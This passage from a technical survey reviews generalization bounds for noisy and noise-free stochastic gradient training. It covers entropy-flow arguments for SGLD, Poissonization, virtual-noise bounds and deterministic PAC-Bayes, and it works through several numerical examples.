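The entropy-flow bounds hold even if SGLD never gets close to the Gibbs posterior, but finite steps are a problem for them too, because their derivation uses the Fokker–Planck equation. That equation describes Gaussian or stable noise acting in continuous time, whereas training updates the weights in discrete steps. One could estimate how far SGLD is from its continuous-time limit, but Mou and colleagues point out that such estimates usually grow at least linearly with the number of parameters. There are ways to avoid this comparison.

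### A diffusion inside each step

With weight decay $\lambda$, an SGLD step moves the weights from $w_k$ to

$$w_{k+1}=(1-\lambda\eta)w_k-\eta g_k+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the minibatch gradient of the training loss at $w_k$. Mou and colleagues freeze this gradient and run a diffusion from $\theta_0=w_k$ for a short time $\tau$:

$$d\theta_s=-(\lambda\theta_s+g_k)\,ds+\sqrt{2/\beta'}\;dB_s.$$

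The solution is Gaussian, with mean $e^{-\lambda\tau}w_k-(1-e^{-\lambda\tau})g_k/\lambda$ and variance $(1-e^{-2\lambda\tau})/(\beta'\lambda)$. It has exactly the distribution of the SGLD step if

$$\tau=-\frac1\lambda\ln(1-\lambda\eta),\qquad \beta'=\beta\Big(1-\frac{\lambda\eta}2\Big).$$

We can treat the step as a diffusion without approximation error. For $\lambda=0.0005$ and $\eta=0.1$, $\tau$ and $\beta'$ differ from $\eta$ and $\beta$ by 0.0025%.

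The drift still depends on where the step began, so $\theta_s$ alone doesn't determine it. But the density of $\theta_s$ obeys a Fokker–Planck equation in which $h_s(w)$, the average of $g_k$ over all starting points that lead to $\theta_s=w$, replaces $g_k$. Averaging can't increase a mean square, so $\mathbb{E}\|h_s\|^2\le\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2$. The weight decay has to act on the current position $\theta_s$, as it does here, rather than on the starting point, so that it cancels against the gradient of the log prior.

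We can now use the continuous-time argument inside the step. Take the prior $\pi=N(0,\sigma^2I)$ with $\sigma^2=1/(\beta'\lambda)$, which the diffusion leaves unchanged when there is no data gradient. Then $\frac{d}{ds}\mathrm{KL}\le-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{\beta'}2\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2$, and integrating from 0 to $\tau$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{k+1}\|\pi)\le(1-\lambda\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_k\|\pi)+\frac{\beta\eta}2\Big(1-\frac{\lambda\eta}2\Big)\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2.$$

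Every step therefore shrinks the contribution of each earlier gradient by a factor $1-\lambda\eta$. With the values above, a contribution falls by a factor of $e$ in 20,000 steps, or 40 passes through 50,000 images in minibatches of 100. If the mean squared gradient norm stays at $G^2$, the KL divergence levels off at or below $\frac{\beta G^2}{2\lambda}(1-\frac{\lambda\eta}2)$. This is slightly less than the continuous-time limit, so discrete steps don't loosen the bound, although large steps may lead to larger gradients. Small minibatches do loosen it, because $\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2$ includes the variance of the minibatch gradient.

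Mou and colleagues state a more general but looser theorem. It allows the step sizes $\eta_k$ to vary and training to start from any Gaussian $N(0,\sigma_0^2I)$. The prior then changes along the run, following the same noise and weight decay without the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to an unspecified constant, the gap after $K$ steps is at most

$$\nu\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k\,e^{-R_k}\,\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2+\frac{\ln(K/\delta)+\ln\ln(KL)}{n}}.$$

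The theorem requires a sub-Gaussian evaluation loss, a training loss with gradient norm at most $L$, and $\lambda\eta_k<1/2$ at every step. If $0<\lambda\le1/(\beta\sigma_0^2)$, the exponent is $R_k=\frac\lambda2(T_K-T_k)$, where $T_k$ is the sum of the first $k$ step sizes. For long runs with a steady gradient norm, the resulting KL term is four times the limit from our recursion. A factor of two comes from the theorem's log-Sobolev constant, and the other factor of two comes from rounding up the coefficient of the squared gradient.

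With stronger weight decay, the starting distribution is wider than the one that weight decay and noise maintain. Old gradients fade slowly at first, at rate $3/(8\beta\sigma_0^2)$, and later at rate $\lambda/4$. Without weight decay, the prior keeps widening and old gradients fade only polynomially. At a constant step size, a gradient from halfway through a long run keeps about 84% of its weight, and one from 1% of the way through keeps about 32%.

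*Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) still uses a diffusion inside each step. The drift of this diffusion is the difference between the gradients from two data sets, and the paper uses the log-Sobolev inequality for the Gaussian noise accumulated since the step began.

### The same result without a diffusion

We can also get the recursion by splitting the step in two. Let $a=1-\lambda\eta$ and move the weights first to

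$$v=\sqrt a\,w_k+\sigma\sqrt{1-a}\;\xi',$$

where $\xi'$ is standard Gaussian noise. This half-step uses no data and leaves $\pi$ unchanged. By the log-Sobolev inequality, it multiplies the KL divergence from $\pi$ by at most $a$. Then set

$$w_{k+1}=\sqrt a\,v-\eta g_k+\sigma\sqrt{1-a}\;\xi''.$$

The two noises add up to the SGLD noise, so $w_{k+1}$ has the right distribution. We compare the joint distribution of $(v,w_{k+1})$ with its distribution when training starts from $\pi$ and ignores the data. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between these joint distributions is at most the KL divergence between the two distributions of $v$ plus $\eta^2\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2/(2\sigma^2(1-a))$. Dropping $v$ from the pair can't increase the divergence. Substituting $\sigma^2=1/(\beta'\lambda)$ gives the recursion above, with the same constants.

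Both proofs of the recursion need Gaussian noise in every direction at every step, so they don't cover plain SGD.

### A random number of steps

Dupuis and colleagues extend entropy flow to any algorithm that applies the same random rule at every step, with or without added noise. They do this by making the *number of steps* random. Let $N_t$ be a Poisson random variable with mean $t$, independent of everything else, and let $Y_t=X_{N_t}$ be the iterate after $N_t$ steps. The process $Y_t$ is called the *Poissonization* of the algorithm. Its steps happen at random times, on average one per unit of time, so $t$ is the expected number of steps, whereas in Langevin dynamics it was the number of steps times $\eta$.

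Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of $Y_t$, and let $\rho P_S$ be the distribution after applying one training step on the data $S$ to a draw from $\rho$. In a short time $dt$ the clock rings with probability $dt$, so $\rho_{t+dt}=(1-dt)\rho_t+dt\,\rho_tP_S$, and

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\rho_tP_S-\rho_t.$$

Dupuis and colleagues call this a Boltzmann equation. It replaces the Fokker–Planck equation and requires no assumption about the form of the noise. The distribution now changes smoothly even though each run still jumps.

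We also need a data-free step $P$ that leaves the prior $\pi$ unchanged, such as weight decay plus noise. For any function $f$ of the weights, write $P_Sf(w)$ and $Pf(w)$ for the average of $f$ after one step of each kind from $w$. Let $v_t=\rho_t/\pi$ be the density ratio. Differentiating the KL divergence gives $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[P_S\ln v_t-\ln v_t]$, and adding and subtracting $P\ln v_t$ splits it into

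$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\big[P_S\ln v_t-P\ln v_t\big]}_{\Delta_t}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\big[\ln v_t-P\ln v_t\big]}_{\mathcal E_t}.$$

This formula is exact. The *expansion term* $\Delta_t$ measures how much further the training step moves the weights towards regions of high density ratio than the data-free step does. The *Dirichlet form* $\mathcal E_t$, which takes the place of the relative Fisher information, measures how much the data-free step lowers the log ratio on average.

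The formula holds if the initial distribution has finite KL divergence from the prior and its density ratio to the prior is bounded away from zero. A training step must also never put probability where the prior has none, and the KL divergence must stay finite after one more step. SGLD with Lipschitz gradients satisfies the conditions on the training step.

The prior can also change with time, as long as it follows a Poissonized data-free process.

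### The modified log-Sobolev inequality

To get exponential forgetting, we need a lower bound on the Dirichlet form in terms of the KL divergence. The pair $(\pi,P)$ satisfies a *modified log-Sobolev inequality* with constant $r$ if, for every distribution $\rho$ with density ratio $v=\rho/\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\ln v-P\ln v\big]\ge r\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi).$$

The rate of change is then at most $\Delta_t-r\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)$, and Grönwall's lemma gives

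$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le e^{-rT}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi)+\int_0^Te^{-r(T-t)}\Delta_t\,dt.$$

For a sub-Gaussian loss, Dupuis and colleagues substitute this into the PAC-Bayes bound of Dupuis and Şimşekli. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result bounds the average gap of $Y_T$ for every $T$ simultaneously. Without the inequality, we know only that the Dirichlet form is non-negative, and the bound grows with the integral of $\Delta_t$.

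To find $r$, we can rewrite the Dirichlet form by inserting the density of $\rho P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\ln v-P\ln v\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho P\|\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho P\|\rho).$$

The last term can't be negative, so if a data-free step always removes at least a fraction $r$ of the KL divergence from the prior, the inequality holds with constant $r$. Dupuis and colleagues prove this for reversible $P$, meaning that under $\pi$ the process looks the same forwards and backwards in time, but the identity shows that reversibility isn't necessary.

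For the usual prior, the data-free step is a discrete *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck* process, $w\mapsto(1-\lambda\eta)w+s\xi$, which leaves $N(0,\sigma^2I)$ with $\sigma^2=s^2/(1-(1-\lambda\eta)^2)$ unchanged. It is an ordinary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck diffusion observed at regular times, so the Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality applies, and each step multiplies the KL divergence by at most $(1-\lambda\eta)^2$. This gives

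$$r=1-(1-\lambda\eta)^2=2\lambda\eta-\lambda^2\eta^2.$$

The constant $r$ can't be improved, because the ratio of the Dirichlet form to the KL divergence gets arbitrarily close to it. For $\rho=N(0,q\sigma^2)$ in one dimension, the ratio is $r(q-1)^2/\big(q(q-1-\ln q)\big)$, which is $1.63r$ at $q=2$, $1.04r$ at $q=100$, and tends to $r$ as $q$ grows. Dupuis and colleagues usually use the simpler value $\lambda\eta$, which is about half as large as $r$.

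### The expansion term with noise

If each training step adds noise, we can compare the two possible next steps from the same weights $w$. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to these two distributions, $P_S(w)$ and $P(w)$, gives for any $q>0$

$$P_S\ln v_t(w)-P\ln v_t(w)\le\frac1q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_S(w)\,\|\,P(w)\big)+\Big[\frac1q\ln P(v_t^q)(w)-P\ln v_t(w)\Big].$$

The KL divergence here is for a single step from known weights and is easy to compute for Gaussian noise. For small $q$, the bracket is approximately $q/2$ times the variance of $\ln v_t$ over one data-free step. The free parameter $q$ serves the same purpose as Young's inequality in continuous time.

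Dupuis and colleagues interpret the variance as a measure of sharpness. Near the Gibbs posterior, $\ln v_t$ is approximately $-\beta L_S$ plus a constant, so the variance is about $\beta^2$ times that of the training loss under the step's noise. It is large in a narrow valley and small in a flat one. (They leave out the factor $\beta^2$.)

For SGLD, the bracket can be absorbed into the Dirichlet form, and their bound is

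$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le e^{-\lambda\eta T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi)+\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda\eta}2\Big)\int_0^Te^{-\lambda\eta(T-t)}\,\mathbb{E}\|g(Y_t)\|^2\,dt,$$

where $g(Y_t)$ is the minibatch gradient at $Y_t$. It requires $\lambda\eta<1$ but no limit on the gradient norm. They add that the proof also works without weight decay if the loss is dissipative.

They present this result as a sanity check, and it has a shorter proof. The exact flow also equals $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_tP_S\|\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_tP_S\|\rho_t)$. Dropping the last term and using the one-step recursion for SGLD gives the same bound. The recursion also holds for the actual iterate after a fixed number of steps, so SGLD doesn't need Poissonization.

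### The expansion term without noise

Plain SGD can reach only finitely many points in one step from given weights, one for each possible minibatch, so its one-step KL divergence from a Gaussian step is infinite. However, the exact flow depends on the training step only through the average of $\ln v_t$ after it, and this average can be finite.

Draw $U$ from the training step and $V$ from the data-free step, both starting at $w$, and make them as close as possible. If the slope of the log ratio grows at most linearly, $\|\nabla\ln v_t(w)\|\le c_1\|w\|+c_2$, then integrating it along the line from $V$ to $U$ gives

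$$\ln v_t(U)-\ln v_t(V)\le\|U-V\|\Big(\frac{c_1}2\|U\|+\frac{c_1}2\|V\|+c_2\Big).$$

The expansion term is therefore at most the root-mean-square distance between the two steps times a root-mean-square slope. The smallest such distance is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which stays finite without noise. The disadvantage is that a training step now contributes in proportion to $\eta\|g\|$, whereas a Gaussian step contributes in proportion to $\eta\|g\|^2$ with a factor $\beta$ that we know in advance. The slope $c_1\|w\|+c_2$ replaces $\beta\|g\|$, and nobody knows how large this slope is for a neural network.

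### SGD with noise on the last iterate

For SGD with weight decay, Dupuis and colleagues avoid the unknown slope by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ only to the final weights, so the noise doesn't affect training. The prior is $N(0,\sigma^2I)$. They assume that the minibatch gradient norm never exceeds $L$ and that the weights start within a distance $L/\lambda$ of the origin. The weights then stay within that distance throughout training. They also assume that the initial density ratio is bounded away from zero near the origin.

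The noise smooths the distribution, so that the slope of the log ratio at a point is $1/\sigma^2$ times the average of the noise-free weights that could have led there. It is at most $L/(\lambda\sigma^2)$. For the distribution $\bar\rho_T$ of the noisy weights, this leads to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho_T\|\pi)\le\frac{\eta L}{\lambda\sigma^2}\int_0^Te^{-\lambda\eta(T-t)}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g(Y_t)\|^2}\;dt+e^{-\lambda\eta T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi).$$

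Earlier bounds that use noise SGD never adds sum over all steps with no such fading. But a much simpler argument does better here. Given $Y_T$, the noisy weights are Gaussian with the same variance as the prior, so by convexity

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho_T\|\pi)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\|Y_T\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The weights are at most as large as the decaying sum of the gradients that produced them. Apart from the starting point's contribution, which decays at the same rate, this bound is at most half of the integral above. One can also estimate it from the final weights alone.

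Even the simpler bound is weak for large networks. With $L=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the weights stay within 100 of the origin. If the Inception network is at that limit, its weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.078. Reducing the KL divergence to 5,000, a tenth of the number of images, requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight, which is 13 times the size of the weights. The bound is then of little use for the original network, whose gap may be very different from that of the noisy one.

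### Noise inside the gradient

One can also evaluate the gradient at randomly shifted weights and take a full-batch step without adding noise to the result:

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\eta\nabla L_S(X_k+\sigma\xi_k).$$

On average, this is like gradient descent on the training loss plus $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of its second derivatives, so it should favour flatter regions. Dupuis and colleagues know of no earlier explicit generalisation bound for this method. They assume that the loss on every example is twice differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient, and *strongly convex*, with curvature at least $m$ in every direction, where $\eta m<1$. The prior is $N(0,\sigma^2m\eta/(2-m\eta)I)$. With $\hat L(w)=L_S(w)/m-\|w\|^2/2$, their bound is

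$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le\int_0^Te^{-\eta m(T-t)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[2\,\nabla^2\hat L+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|\nabla\hat L\|^2\Big]dt+e^{-\eta mT}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi).$$

Here $\nabla^2\hat L$ is the sum of second derivatives, and the expectation is over $Y_t$ plus the noise. For a quadratic loss with curvature exactly $m$ in every direction, the bound is nearly exact after long training. But in a direction with curvature $2m$ and its minimum at the origin, with $\eta m=0.01$, the exact KL divergence levels off at 0.16, while the bound gives about 300. Each step's noise has four times the variance of the data-free step's noise, and the bound adds a contribution for this difference at each of the last hundred or so steps, even though the final distribution has only about twice the variance of the prior.

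The theorem also uses the training loss for evaluation and requires it to be sub-Gaussian with the same variance at all weights. The squared loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$ fails this condition because its fluctuations grow with $w$. A separate bounded evaluation loss would avoid the problem, since the bound on the KL divergence doesn't depend on the evaluation loss.

### Plain SGD under a growth condition

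For SGD with weight decay and no noise at all, Dupuis and colleagues start from the prior $N(0,\sigma^2I)$ and assume that $\|\nabla\ln v_t(w)\|\le c_1\|w\|+c_2$ throughout training. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le\int_0^Te^{-\lambda\eta(T-t)}\,D_t\,(c_1D_t+c_1M_t+c_2)\,dt,$$

with $D_t^2=\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g(Y_t)\|^2+2\sigma^2\lambda\eta d$ and $M_t^2=\mathbb{E}\|Y_t\|^2$. The number of parameters $d$ comes in because the data-free step has noise in every direction and the SGD step doesn't. For the Inception network with $\lambda\eta=0.00005$, the integral levels off at no less than about $260{,}000\,\sigma c_2$. If the posterior were simply the prior shifted by a KL divergence of 100, $\sigma c_2$ would be about 14 (with $c_1=0$), and the bound would be 3.6 million.

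The growth condition is also hard to satisfy for long. Without noise, gradient descent on a convex loss concentrates the distribution of the weights towards a point, so the log density becomes steeper. In the one-parameter problem with loss $\frac12(w-\bar z)^2$, $\bar z=1$, $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and negligible weight decay, $c_1+c_2$ must exceed 20,000 by time $T=1{,}000$. Dupuis and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring that SGD not converge too fast to a singular distribution. They title their SGD section "Toward generalization bounds", which seems a fair description.

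### From the random stopping time to the actual iterate

All four of these bounds limit the gap of $Y_T$, which is an average over stopping times:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}(Y_T)]=\sum_{k\ge0}e^{-T}\frac{T^k}{k!}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}(X_k)].$$

The number of steps has mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt T$. At $T=10{,}000$, about 95% of the weight falls within 200 steps of the mean, so the average should be close to the gap of $X_{10{,}000}$ unless the gap changes quickly or oscillates. Drawing the number of steps from a Poisson distribution before training would make the bound apply exactly.

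Dupuis and colleagues prove that the difference between the gaps of $X_k$ and $Y_k$ vanishes if training converges to some distribution and the loss is bounded. Suppose that after $k$ steps the probability of any event differs from its limit by at most $Ca^k$, for some $a<1$. For a loss between 0 and 1, their argument then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}(X_k)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}(Y_k)]\big|\le4C\,e^{-(1-a)k}.$$

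The printed constant is 2, but it should be 4, because the difference between two risks can range from $-1$ to 1, which adds another factor of 2. With $C=1$ and $a=0.99$, the difference is below 0.0002 after 1,000 steps. With $a=0.9999$, the bound is still about 1.5 after 10,000 steps, which is useless because the difference can't exceed 1. The limiting distribution can depend on the data and on the starting point, so training doesn't have to reach the same low-loss region from every initialisation.

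Noise-free gradient descent that converges to a single point fails this condition when it starts from a continuous distribution, because the iterate has probability zero of being exactly at that point at any finite step. A second version of the theorem measures convergence by Wasserstein distance and covers this case, but it requires a Lipschitz loss, which excludes the error rate.

Poissonization also requires the same update rule at every step. This excludes learning-rate schedules and shuffling the data once per pass, because shuffling makes the next minibatch depend on which examples the pass has already used. The interpolation of Mou and colleagues handles schedules, but only for training with Gaussian noise.

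## Training without added noise

People usually train neural networks with plain SGD. With the data, starting weights and batch order fixed, it always ends at the same point, so most of the methods so far give an infinite KL divergence. Randomising the batch order doesn't help, because there are only finitely many orders and so finitely many end points.

*Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) approximates SGD with a stochastic differential equation and applies the bounds for noisy training to the equation. The result holds for SGD itself only as far as the approximation is accurate. Two other approaches leave SGD unchanged. One adds noise only in the proof, and the other uses the randomness of the initial weights.

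### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define a fictitious path next to the real one:

$$\tilde w_{k+1}=\tilde w_k-\eta g_k+s\,\xi_k,\qquad \tilde w_0=w_0.$$

Here $g_k$ is the minibatch gradient at the real weights $w_k$, and $\xi_k$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The fictitious path is therefore the real path plus accumulated noise, $\tilde w_k=w_k+u_k$ with $u_k\sim N(0,ks^2I)$. The noise does not affect training.

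We can bound the information in $\tilde w_K$ almost as for SGLD. Take a reference path with the same noise that follows the population gradient $\nabla R(\tilde w_k)$ and so ignores the training set. By the chain rule, step $k$ adds at most $\frac{\eta^2}{2s^2}\mathbb{E}\|g_k-\nabla R(\tilde w_k)\|^2$ to the information. Splitting this difference at $\nabla R(w_k)$ gives two terms, and a third accounts for moving from $\tilde w_K$ back to $w_K$:

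$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(w_K)-\hat R_S(w_K)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^2}{n}\,\frac{\eta^2}{s^2}\sum_{k}(V_k+\Gamma_k)}+|P|.$$

- **Gradient variance**, $V_k=\mathbb{E}\|g_k-\nabla R(w_k)\|^2$, is the mean squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the population gradient.
- **Gradient sensitivity**, $\Gamma_k=\mathbb{E}\|\nabla R(w_k)-\nabla R(w_k+u_k)\|^2$, measures how much the accumulated noise would change the population gradient.
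- **The output penalty**, $P$, is the average rise in training loss when we add $u_K$ to the final weights, minus the average rise in population loss.

The theorem of Neu and colleagues has 4 instead of 2 under the root, but their printed proof gives 8. The comparison above is shorter than their proof and gives 2.

More noise reduces the information but usually raises the penalty. The bound holds for every noise level that does not depend on the run, so we can choose the best one without retraining. With SGLD, we would have to choose the noise level before training.

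The penalty can be severe in high dimensions. If we know only that the second derivative of the loss is at most 1 in size in every direction, then keeping $|P|$ below 0.1 for the Inception network limits the total noise to a standard deviation of 0.00025 per weight. With 50,000 images and a loss between 0 and 1, keeping the other term below 0.1 as well means that the final weight vector can vary between training sets by a root-mean-square distance of only about 0.011. A useful bound therefore needs a loss whose second derivatives are much smaller than 1 in most directions.

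For smooth losses and a single pass through the data, Neu and colleagues bound the gap at order $n^{-1/3}$ with small batches and step sizes of order $1/n$. The bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ with batches and step counts of order $\sqrt n$ and step sizes of order $1/\sqrt n$. They acknowledge that the bound improves with larger batches, which tend to generalise worse in practice, and that it doesn't improve when we average the iterates, because it counts the information in the whole path. They also doubt that these three terms are the right quantities, and acknowledge that their theorem does not explain why SGD would reach places where the terms are small.

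### Removing the gradient sensitivity

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove $\Gamma_k$ by having the reference path take the step $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[g_k]$. The expectation is over data sets and runs, so the step no longer depends on the weights. Each step then adds at most $\eta^2D_k/(2s^2)$, where $D_k=\mathbb{E}\|g_k-\mathbb{E}[g_k]\|^2$ is the *gradient dispersion*.

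In a single pass, $D_k$ is at least as large as $V_k$, but after many passes it can be smaller. If the network fits every training example perfectly, the minibatch gradients and $D_k$ are zero, whereas $V_k$ is the squared norm of the population gradient, which need not be small.

Wang and Mao also assume that noise doesn't lower the population loss on average. To second order, the penalty is then at most $\tfrac12Ks^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2L_S(w_K)]$, where $\nabla^2L_S$ is the sum of second derivatives of the training loss. Choosing the best $s$ gives

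$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\lesssim\frac32\left(\frac{\nu^2K}{n}\;\eta^2\sum_kD_k\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2L_S(w_K)]\right)^{1/3}.$$

They estimated the bound for a small fully connected network on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. It followed the trend of the measured generalisation gap as network width and the fraction of random labels changed. With noisy labels, the gradient dispersion fell, rose and fell again during training, and the rise began about when training and test accuracy started to diverge. When 20% of the training and test labels were random, clipping the gradients at that point kept test accuracy on MNIST at about 80%, where the best possible is about 82%.

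The penalty also motivates a training method that averages the loss over the current weights and several randomly shifted copies. For the convolutional network VGG16, ten copies raised the test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.2% to 75.1%, and on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 94.5%. These gains are evidence that flatness helps, but we can infer little from them about how tight the bound is.

### Noise that follows the run

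Fixed noise can't adapt to gradients that are large early in training and small later. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, Partohaghighi (2026) lets the covariance of the fictitious noise at each step depend on the weights, minibatches and gradients up to that point, but not on the current gradient. For example, one could scale the noise in each coordinate by a running average of past squared gradients, as the Adam optimiser does for its steps.

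Given the history, the noise is still Gaussian, so the one-step comparison works. But the reference path must ignore the training set, and the noise level now depends on it. If the actual variance is $s_k^2$ and the reference has to use $\bar s_k^2$, the mismatch adds

$$\frac d2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s_k^2}{\bar s_k^2}-1-\ln\frac{s_k^2}{\bar s_k^2}\Big]$$

to the information at every step. For the Inception network, a 10% mismatch adds about 3,900 nats per step. Even a 1% mismatch adds 41, which comes to 41,000 nats over 1,000 steps. The cost disappears if the rule for the noise doesn't use the data or reads the level from the fictitious path itself. Without such a rule, adaptive noise in every direction looks too expensive for large networks.

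Partohaghighi's analysis of the penalty $P$ is more encouraging. To second order, $P$ is half the difference between the curvatures of the training and population losses, weighted by the noise covariance, so noise adds nothing to it in directions where the two curvatures agree.

### Using the flat directions

Neu and colleagues also give a bound that ignores the path and uses only the final weights. With total noise variance $\tau^2$ per weight and the average output as reference, it becomes

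$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2}{n\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|w_K-\mathbb{E}[w_K]\big\|^2}+|P|.$$

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, found this version tighter than Wang and Mao's bound, because gradient fluctuations at different steps partly cancel in the final weights. It had been expected to be much weaker for SGD.

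Their own bound first shifts the final weights by a vector $\Delta$, which may depend on everything in the run, including the data. The distance under the root becomes $\|w_K+\Delta-\mathbb{E}[w_K]\|$, and the penalty accounts for the shift as well as the noise. If different training sets give weights that differ mainly in flat directions, $\Delta$ can remove most of the difference with little change in the loss.

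Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks at each setting, each on a different 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and measured the gap in capped cross-entropy. The table gives typical sizes of the information term before dividing by the noise, and the best noise variance per step for the runs with different learning rates and batch sizes:

| Bound | Information term | Noise variance per step |
|---|---|---|
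| Wang and Mao | $10^0$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Neu and colleagues, final weights only | $10^{-2}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Peng and colleagues | $10^{-8}$ | $1.9\times10^{-10}$ |

Over 10,000 steps, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.4 per weight in the first row and 0.0014 in the last. A second-order expansion of the loss is doubtful at the larger value. When Peng and colleagues used the curvature of the population loss in the two older bounds, the estimated penalty became negative, and optimising the noise gave a bound of minus infinity.

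As the batch size shrank, the true gap fell while Wang and Mao's bound rose. The new bound also fell, and was only a few per cent above the gap.

This tightness is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that $\Delta$ moves every output to the average $\mathbb{E}[w_K]$. The information is then zero without any added noise. The average output doesn't depend on the particular training set, so it has no generalisation gap. The penalty therefore equals the gap we wanted to bound, and the inequality reduces to the trivial fact that the gap is at most itself. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far $\Delta$ moves the weights towards the average, and the main experiments use $\lambda=10^9$, which moves them almost all the way. The computed value is then close to a second-order estimate of the gap from gradients and curvatures on held-out data. Peng and colleagues report that the penalty makes up nearly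 all of their bound, and they call its reliance on population gradients the major limitation.

The same shift also gets around a known failure of information-theoretic bounds in convex optimisation.

### The initial distribution as prior

Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, derive generalisation bounds without adding noise, even in the proof. They use the distribution $\rho_0$ of the initial weights as the prior. Gradient flow, $\dot w_t=-\nabla L_S(w_t)$, transforms $\rho_0$ into a posterior $\rho_T$ that still has a density, and we can calculate this density at the trained weights.

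Without noise, the Fokker–Planck equation becomes $\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla L_S)=\nabla\rho_t\cdot\nabla L_S+\rho_t\nabla^2L_S$. If we follow one run, its movement changes the density at its position by a further $\nabla\rho_t\cdot\dot w_t=-\nabla\rho_t\cdot\nabla L_S$, which cancels the first term. So

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\rho_t(w_t)=\nabla^2L_S(w_t).$$

Where the loss curves upwards, neighbouring runs converge and the density rises. Integrating, and then comparing with the prior at the final weights, gives

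$$\ln\frac{\rho_T(w_T)}{\rho_0(w_T)}=\ln\frac{\rho_0(w_0)}{\rho_0(w_T)}+\int_0^T\nabla^2L_S(w_t)\,dt.$$

For $\rho_0=N(0,\sigma^2I)$, the first term on the right is $(\|w_T\|^2-\|w_0\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. This is the log ratio that the single-draw theorem requires, so the bound holds with high probability over the data and the initial weights. We can compute it from the training run alone. We must fix $T$ in advance, but choosing among $m$ candidate times adds only $\ln m$.

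The bound worsens with training time because the integral keeps growing after the weights have settled at a minimum. In the earlier one-parameter problem with $\bar z=1$ and prior $N(0,1)$, the posterior has standard deviation $e^{-T}$ and its KL divergence from the prior is $T-e^{-T}+e^{-2T}$. The divergence is about 10 at $T=10$ and 100 at $T=100$, although the weight hardly moves after $T=5$. With Langevin dynamics at $\beta=1{,}000$, it levels off at 3.45 because the noise stops the posterior from getting narrower.

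Weight decay has the same effect. With $\lambda=0.0005$ and no data, it shrinks the weights of the Inception network enough to give a KL divergence of 303,000 by $T=1{,}000$, which is 200 passes through 50,000 images at a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 100. Without weight decay, the integral stays below 5,000 over the same time only if the sum of second derivatives over all 1.6 million weights averages less than 5.

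For a classifier that is linear in fixed features and trained with cross-entropy, Clerico and colleagues calculate $\nabla^2L_S$ exactly and find that it shrinks as the predictions become confident. If the training loss falls like $1/t$, the integral then grows only like $\ln T$. With random features, $\nabla^2L_S$ also stays bounded as the number of features grows.

For discrete steps, the integral becomes a sum. Step $k$ adds $\sum_i\ln\frac{1}{1-\eta h_i}$, where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives at $w_k$. The step must not map two different weight vectors to the same point. Clerico and colleagues ensure this by requiring $\eta\le1/(2M)$, where $M$ is the largest curvature on the path. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable for step sizes almost four times as large. For SGD, $h_i$ are computed from the minibatch loss at each step.

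Each step with momentum 0.9 multiplies volumes in the joint space of weights and velocities by $0.9^d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. This adds $d\ln(1/0.9)$ to the log density, about 174,000 nats for the Inception network. The paper's formula subtracts this term, but its general theorem implies that it should be added. With a Gaussian start, the change in the size of the weights and velocities can offset at most $d$ nats on average, so with 50,000 images the bound is useless within ten steps, whatever the data. Clerico and colleagues leave numerical tests of the bound's tightness to future work.

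### Final flatness or curvature along the path

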